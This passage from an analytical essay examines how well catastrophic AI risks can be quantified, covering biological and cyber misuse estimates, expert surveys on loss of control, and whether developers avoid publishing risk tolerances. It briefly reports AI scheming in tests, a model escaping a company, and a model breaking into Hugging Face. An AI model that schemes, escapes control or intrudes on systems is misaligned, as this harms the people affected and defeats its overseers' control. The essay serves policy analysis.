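| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the experiment found no significant difference. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the forecasters expected later ones to help more.

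Virologists made the worst predictions, although the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking. Specialists may find it hard to imagine how a complete beginner fails. A company that asked only virologists about biological risk might therefore get a worse answer than one that also asked good general forecasters.

The two studies also found that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, but overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. An estimate based on the test score alone could have prompted warnings too early, while one based on experts' expectations about AI progress could have prompted them too late.

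The experiment affected the forecasts of an actual outbreak much less. Before they saw the results, the 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Accidental releases from laboratories counted as human-caused. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a factor of 200. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

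Parry and colleagues found that the answers became noticeably closer together after the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions. This suggests that evidence can narrow the range. But the forecasters may also have moved towards the group without learning much about the real risk, and their agreement doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

The forecasters also estimated how the result of a future trial would change the risk. If AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median estimated risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thus treated laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, since they expected a fivefold gain in skill to roughly double the risk. A developer would need this kind of link between skill and risk to turn a test result into a risk estimate.

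One can also estimate the probability from its parts. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on GovAI's website, combines past cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events in a simple model. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The estimated chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which adds 12,000 expected deaths. The website's summary of the report gives lower probabilities, 0.1% and 0.6%, but a similar expected loss of about 10,000 deaths.

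These results are surprisingly close to the Forecasting Research Institute's, although the two exercises use different definitions of the event. The agreement is only modestly reassuring, because both exercises depend partly on expert judgment and the experts may share the same mistaken assumptions. Older forecasts differed much more. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median biological risk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.8%. People disagree most about the most extreme events, for which there is also the least evidence.

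### Cyberattacks: more data, but an unstable total

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so they should be easier to estimate. Researchers from SaferAI and several other organisations have tried. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They calculated each annual loss as a product:

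annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for attacks made without AI, using threat reports and past attacks. They then estimated how it would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two tests of hacking skill. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they invited supplied these estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other attacks, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers. They then drew many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the annual loss.

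In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, they appeared to reduce it. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might slow down highly skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how the experts expressed uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI on the attacks.

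The human and simulated experts mostly agreed on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage. For the ransomware attack that both groups assessed, the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because the researchers had told them it could solve the easier ones too.

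Small uncertainties also combine into large ones. If each of the four factors is known only to within a tenfold range, their product has a range of about a hundredfold when the errors are independent and ten thousandfold when they all go the same way. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in their estimate, so better data on one of them would not help much. Their model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses had ten factors once they had divided the attack into steps, and Jackson and colleagues point out that ten factors have 45 pairs that might be correlated. Most current models assume no correlations, which analysts can rarely justify. Murray and colleagues partly allowed for correlations by asking how likely each step was if the previous one had succeeded.

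Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for identifying which steps of an attack AI makes easier and where experts disagree. Better data may be hard to get, since victims often keep attacks secret and attackers seldom publicise their failures. The models also cover ordinary financial losses rather than a single catastrophic attack, and records are scarcest for the largest attacks.

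### Loss of control: mostly opinion

Researchers can study misuse by looking at past attacks or giving volunteers a laboratory task, but loss of control has no comparable record. Ziosi and colleagues say this missing history makes loss of control particularly hard to quantify. They add that a frontier AI risk may involve several interacting scenarios rather than one sequence of events. An analyst who estimated one scenario precisely might therefore still learn little about the total risk.

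*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The experts were asked how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. On average, those who assessed misaligned AI put the probability at about 17% if organisations and governments took no further measures, and at 9% if they took practical and cost-effective ones.

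Those averages are far above any limit discussed for nuclear or chemical plants. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and there are good reasons to heed that warning. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe, although the loss is much less extreme. The experts may also have imagined different events and different preventive measures. The average probability of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, even with preventive measures in place.

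The estimate also depends on how the experts' answers are averaged. If five experts answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, but the 10% answer raises the mean to about 2.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians and Saeri and colleagues reported means, so comparing their figures directly would exaggerate their disagreement.

An earlier forecasting tournament produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues explain that the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in their survey. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Even within the tournament, the highest figure was 35 times the lowest.

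Laboratory measurements can inform parts of the estimate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that cut scheming from over 10% of tests to under 1%. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims other than those the developer intended. The results show that the training helped in those tests, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires estimates of how often a model would scheme in real use, whether anyone would notice, and what it could do before people stopped it. There are some data on the first two and almost none on the third.

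### The reactor study and the space shuttle

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group appointed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

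The Lewis group nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more. The study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its absolute figures were in doubt.

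The NRC adopted numeric safety goals in 1986, eleven years after the study, even though in 1990 it still thought risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. This undermines the argument that a regulator must measure a risk accurately before setting a number for it. But reactors of the same design run for decades, which gave engineers time to collect failure data and correct their risk models, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year.

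The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows what can happen when an organisation doesn't resolve a large disagreement about risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

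Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission. The 24 successful flights before it showed only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 8, which is consistent with both the engineers' and the managers' estimates. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' figure and nearly 1,500 times the managers'.

Giving a number therefore does not guarantee honesty or care. The managers' 1 in 100,000 looked more exact than a phrase such as "very unlikely" but was much more misleading than the engineers' rough 1 in 100. If NASA had published only the average of the two, or only the managers' figure, outsiders would have missed the most important fact, that people who knew the shuttle well disagreed by a factor of 1,000.

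### A point, a range, an upper bound or a ranking?

The present evidence supports some kinds of estimate much better than others.

| Kind of estimate | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | Too uncertain to decide whether a model meets a limit | Not credible |
| Range | Possible, but often a hundredfold or wider | Possible only as a record of what experts believe |
| Upper bound | Possible for individual steps, such as how often a filter fails in realistic tests | Possible for particular behaviours in tests, if models don't recognise them |
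| Ranking | Fairly good for large differences | Weak |

A range is the most useful choice for biological and cyber misuse. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend that assessors of AI risks in general place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This approach avoids the false precision of a single score, which Ziosi and colleagues warn can hide uncertainty when people use it to compare risks or allocate money.

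The forecasts of a human-caused outbreak show when such a range could support a decision. The middle half of the answers ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 a year. If a regulator had set a limit of 1 in a million for the total risk, at least three-quarters of the forecasters would have put the risk above it. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would have been divided, although most would still have put the risk above it. A regulator could respond to such a split by keeping the limit and demanding stronger safeguards or better evidence.

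An upper bound on the whole risk would be more valuable than a range, because a safety limit is a claim that the risk is no higher than some figure. An upper bound is also the hardest estimate to justify. A quarter of the outbreak forecasters gave a figure of 1% or higher, so the upper quartile of their forecasts, 1%, is not a cautious bound. No survey or model can provide a firm bound if it may leave out important routes to harm.

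Ranking risks or estimating their ratios takes less information than estimating absolute probabilities. Two experts may disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an epidemic and still agree that a set of safeguards would cut it by two-thirds. Every group of forecasters in the follow-up biology study expected the risk to rise as AI gave novices more help. A developer can use this kind of agreement to decide which safeguard to improve first, but needs more than that to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

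Readers can overinterpret even a ranking of risks. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, practically a tie. Ranking those five by their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, which ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%, gives a different order. The survey gives no good reason to treat the first-ranked risk as more urgent than the third.

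Feakins and colleagues suggest relying less on risk calculations and applying the British principle of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable. They note that most published safety arguments for frontier AI are qualitative, and expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for these systems. Even a negligible chance of human extinction could make the calculated risk infinite if the harm counts as infinite.

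This would give developers a reason to keep improving safeguards while estimates are poor, but they would still need some numbers. HSE pairs the principle with an upper limit on risk. A developer also can't apply the test of gross disproportion to a £100 million safeguard without some idea of how much harm it would prevent. If the safeguard would save 10 expected lives, it costs £10 million per life, about six times the value HSE's guidance used in 2008. If it would save 1,000, it costs £100,000 per life, far below that value. To choose between these cases, the developer needs an estimate that is right to within a factor of 100, but not a precise one.

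## Are developers avoiding a number they could give?

Outside researchers have published rough probability ranges for biological and cyber misuse, but no developer appears to have done so in a safety framework or risk report. It is harder to show that developers are avoiding numbers on purpose. An Anthropic employee has described strong pressure inside the company to reach reassuring conclusions, but that pressure concerned capability thresholds. Most other evidence about motives is circumstantial.

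### The charge

Collman, Rogero and Brewer directly accuse developers of avoidance in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. They reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They write that none of the five "state the level of residual risk they consider acceptable", and none includes a plan to quantify the company's estimates.

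They ask for less than SaferAI does. In their view, a framework needn't contain the numbers, because the best estimates will keep changing. But it should describe a process that produces probabilities for known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards. They would accept a guess if the company kept revising it. They also see value in figures that a company gives only to auditors and regulators with the power to stop dangerous research.

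One of their examples concerns AI that is extremely good at persuasion. In 2025 Anthropic promised a "compelling case" that it had not left out any threat posing substantial risk. Yet it left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, which is not evidence that the risk is small. Collman and colleagues argue that evidence of a risk below some stated percentage would have justified the omission.

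Collman and colleagues believe that an honest total would look unacceptable, discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. They conclude that developers are "strongly incentivized to avoid such an accounting". They don't think the missing numbers are a coincidence, but they concede that they "can only guess" how much is due to honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning or cynicism. They expect an honest figure to be damning partly because they consider extinction from frontier AI research very likely. Someone who thought the risk was tiny would see much less for a company to hide.

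The charge that developers are avoiding a number they could give is now partly out of date. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm. But neither has published what probability of harm it considers acceptable.

As SaferAI argues, a developer that states no tolerance still sets one by choosing its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly describes companies' risk thresholds as often implicit in their responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release. An outsider who knew a company's risk estimates could work out its tolerance from these decisions, but outsiders see only the decisions. For example, if a company releases a model whose annual risk it puts at 1 in 5,000, it evidently accepts at least that much risk. If it holds back another model at 1 in 500 because of the danger, its tolerance lies somewhere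 between the two.

A company that never made the estimates couldn't do this calculation either. "Avoiding a number" can therefore mean hiding a figure or never working one out. Collman and colleagues mainly allege the second, in which case there would be no secret document to find.

### Liability, publicity and the freedom to revise

Plaintiffs could use a written limit against a developer in court. Suppose a developer announced that it would accept a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and such an attack then happened. The victims' families could argue that the developer had knowingly accepted those deaths.

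It is plausible that developers are avoiding a number for legal reasons, but this is mostly inferred. SaferAI notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily find that a company had exceeded a stated figure than that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so the law gives developers some reason to prefer vague wording. But the fine is small for companies of this size, and a number could help a defendant show that it had met a standard as strict as those for chemical plants. With vague wording, a jury might have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

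There is better evidence that numbers attract unwelcome attention. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The figure made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a BBC report that comments by Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, prompted calls for governments to do more to regulate AI.

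Coxon also alleged that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". This is one former employee's account of how people talk to journalists, not how they write risk reports. Anyone who concludes from it that developers decided to keep numbers out of their frameworks is making an inference.

There is better evidence that developers want to stay free to revise their policies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that binding commitments proved harder to get right than he had expected, and that he now favours fewer of them and more flexibility. A stated tolerance would limit that flexibility because, as SaferAI points out, it makes any later weakening visible. Without one, readers have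 to compare versions of a policy to see whether it has been weakened. In February 2025, for example, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced that commitment with a statement that it "may" show outside testers unredacted documents.

But Karnofsky was writing about promises to pause and to install particular safeguards, not about probabilities. A company could keep changing its safeguards without changing its numeric tolerance.

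His post also contains the most important evidence about the charge as a whole. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds might have forced Anthropic to pause, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but even as an employee defending the company, he has confirmed part of what Collman and colleagues suspected about its incentives.

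The same evidence supports an argument against a hard numeric limit. If any estimate above 1 in 10,000 would stop development, the people making the estimate would be under similar pressure to keep it below that figure.

### Marginal risk and the competitor clauses

Developers openly give competition as a reason for not binding themselves. It enters their frameworks through marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

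European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. A comparison with competitors' models is the hardest to reconcile with a fixed limit, because the baseline changes whenever a competitor releases a new model.

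Suppose a developer's model would help attackers carry out a mass-casualty attack, and suppose the annual risk of such an attack is 1 in 100,000 if no model of this kind is available and 1 in 1,000 if one is. A second such model would add little risk, because most attackers need only one.

| | Risk with the developer's model | Risk without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a competitor releases a similar model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
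| After a competitor releases one | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 19,000 |

If the developer limits marginal risk to 1 in 10,000, its model fails the test on Monday but passes on Tuesday, after the competitor's release. The developer has changed neither the model nor its safeguards, and the world has become more dangerous. If the limit applied to total risk, the model would fail on both days.

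The competitor can make the same argument, so each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the risk. Yet if both withdrew, the risk would fall by about 99%. Their marginal risks therefore leave out most of the risk they create together. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

Marginal reasoning makes most sense for misuse, where one available model can substitute for another. It is much weaker for loss of control. A model that escapes from one company is just as dangerous if another company has a similar model, so the loss-of-control risks from different companies roughly add up.

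Anthropic's policy has always let it loosen its restrictions in response to some competitors, and this exception has grown. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces the exception's history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly malicious actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, the exception covered any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" then.

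According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it might lower if other developers did not match them. Under Version 3, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out when it will delay work on models at its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their level of safety, again delaying if necessary. It does not promise to delay if competitors are close behind with weak safeguards, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in other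 situations too.

The risk that Anthropic will accept from a given model therefore depends on which other developers have a comparable one. A single figure couldn't express this policy, but two could, such as 1 in 100,000 a year when Anthropic is well ahead and 1 in 1,000 when it is not. Publishing the second figure would show how much extra risk the company would accept because of competition.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and proceeds partly on the grounds that its own models add little, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and regulators. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.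 These requirements are useful checks, but they don't limit how much risk the argument can justify.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a clause on competitors' releases. According to SaferAI, this clause allows the company to judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practices. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If another company's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model might not meet that condition.

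### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic argues in its defence that one cautious developer can't control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy.

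Karnofsky doubts that a pause would work as a warning. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing at such a moment would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't want to commit to one in advance.

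The defence is reasonable, but whether it succeeds depends on numbers that Anthropic has not published. Suppose other developers' models create a risk of 1 in 100 a year and Anthropic's add another 1 in 1,000. By continuing, Anthropic might reduce the risk from the others, for example by discovering safety methods that they adopt. It would need to reduce that risk by more than 10% to make up for the risk it adds. If it reduced it by less, pausing would be safer. Collman and colleagues knew of no published analysis in which Anthropic weighed the risk it creates against the risk it removes. Its risk reports now discuss risks and benefits, but without putting numbers on them.

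A limit also doesn't have to trigger a pause. A company could announce that it considers a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe acceptable, that it estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000, and that it is continuing because stopping alone would make matters worse. When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it similarly suggested that a company might continue for competitive reasons if it told its employees, board and government that its work was no longer safe. METR's suggestion didn't include numbers, but adding them would make it harder for a company to keep that admission vague.

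Competition also can't explain every missing number. Anthropic could have included a maximum probability in its recommendations for the whole industry without putting itself at a disadvantage. Karnofsky gives a technical reason for the lack of detail, saying that nobody yet knows enough to list the safeguards that more advanced models will need. He would prefer a system like drug approval, in which each developer argues that its product is safe. But someone would still have to decide how strong the argument must be, as a drug regulator does, and a recommended maximum probability could have helped with that.

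Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the company as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that if the old promise had stayed, Anthropic could have escaped it by arguing that its marginal risk was small, and would have had an incentive to argue this even if it was false.

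### Personal estimates above 10%

Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the risk of extinction above 10%, but his estimate covers AI as a whole over ten years, including systems that nobody has built yet. He considers the risk from existing models low, so his estimate is compatible with Anthropic's description of the risk from its models as "low".

The risk could be tiny now and still add up to more than 10% over a decade. Suppose it starts at 1 in 250,000 in the first year and triples every year. The total over ten years is about 11%, and most of it comes from the final year. The risk would stay within a regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the first three years, then exceed it in the fourth. The gap between the current risk and the ten-year total is therefore a reason to want a limit in advance, while the risk is still low enough to meet it.

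Personal estimates are also much easier to publish than official ones. An employee can revise an opinion at any time, doesn't have to show how it follows from evidence, and doesn't commit the company to anything. Personal estimates can be extremely wide. Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the risk of a world run by misaligned AI was between 10% and 90% if developers built AI capable of this relatively soon and in roughly the way they were then working. That range honestly reflects his uncertainty, but it would be useless for deciding whether to release a particular model.

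These estimates weaken one possible excuse, that the risk is too uncertain to put a number on. Some people who work on AI safety are willing to give probabilities for events far more speculative than a biological attack with an existing model. A company could do the same for its own models, for instance by publishing the range of its safety staff's estimates.

### Reasons to doubt the charge

Developers don't seem to suppress everything that makes them look bad. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, though it could hardly have expected to keep an attack on another business secret. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors is better evidence of candour, because outsiders might never have learned about the missing biological weapons filters. Anthropic published the finding along with a higher estimate of the past risk. In August it wrote that it had become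 less confident in its low rating for automated research. Anthropic could have left much of this out if it were mainly worried about embarrassment.

Still, admitting a specific failure is different from publishing a risk tolerance, because the company can fix the failure and say so, while the tolerance remains an admission that the company will accept some chance of mass death.

Regulators have no AI products to sell, and they haven't set a number either. The EU's Code of Practice omits a passage, included in an earlier draft, that would have let officials give guidance on unacceptable risk. The lack of a number can therefore be explained without a commercial motive, but developers may still have one, just as officials may have a political motive for not setting a number. Few people want to be responsible for announcing an acceptable number of deaths, although British and American regulators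 eventually did so for other industries.

Developers and industry groups usually give technical reasons for not stating a number. Cohere, for example, excludes some risks from its framework partly because it considers the methods for studying their likelihood immature. This objection has some force. A published figure could also encourage people to game it. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk by multiplying six uncertain factors, and reduces each by a third. Each change might look defensible, but the result falls by a factor of more than eleven, which would turn 1 in 1,000 into less than 1 in 10,000.

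But words are even easier to manipulate, because an analyst can call a risk "low" instead of "moderate" without adjusting any factors. Collman and colleagues acknowledge that critics would dispute a company's figures, and consider such disputes part of the purpose of publishing them.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations imply different predictions about what developers will publish, and some can be compared with what had happened by early December 2026.

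| Explanation | Prediction | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't yet estimate the risk | Numbers where the data are best and words elsewhere | Outside researchers have published ranges for biological and cyber misuse, but no developer appears to have done so in a framework or risk report |
| They intend to give numbers later | A plan to quantify, with a date | None apparent, though Meta has expressed a hope |
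| They fear binding consequences | Numbers once those consequences are gone | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, and its August verdicts were still in words |
| They fear losing to competitors | A number in recommendations for the whole industry | None in Anthropic's recommendations |
| They fear liability or bad publicity | Figures in confidential documents but not in public ones | Unknown |

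The first row suggests that inability is not the whole explanation. A developer that reasonably thinks a hundredfold range is too wide to guide a decision could still publish the range and say so. The lack of a dated plan also suggests that numbers are not a priority. Anthropic now maintains a public roadmap of safety goals, where such a plan would fit naturally. But its policy describes the roadmap as covering security, alignment, safeguards and policy, with no separate heading for estimating risk.

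The third row is more ambiguous. Karnofsky expected that honesty would be easier once an unfavourable finding no longer threatened to stop the company's work. Anthropic raised two of its verdicts in August, which fits that expectation. But it still gave no probabilities, so fear of having to pause was probably not the only obstacle. Technical difficulty, legal caution or habit could also explain the omission, and the published reports don't show which.

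Confidential documents could show whether developers are avoiding a number they could give. Developers that sign the EU's Code must give the AI Office their risk estimates, and a lawsuit could force a company to hand over internal ones. Securities filings might also contain more specific figures, because companies have to describe serious risks to investors. If a company had privately estimated a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe from a model that it publicly called low-risk, the charge of avoidance would be much stronger. If its files instead showed that staff had tried to produce an estimate and disagreed by a factor of 1,000, the technical explanation, that the likelihood can't be estimated reliably, would be more plausible, although the company would still have to explain why it hadn't disclosed the disagreement.
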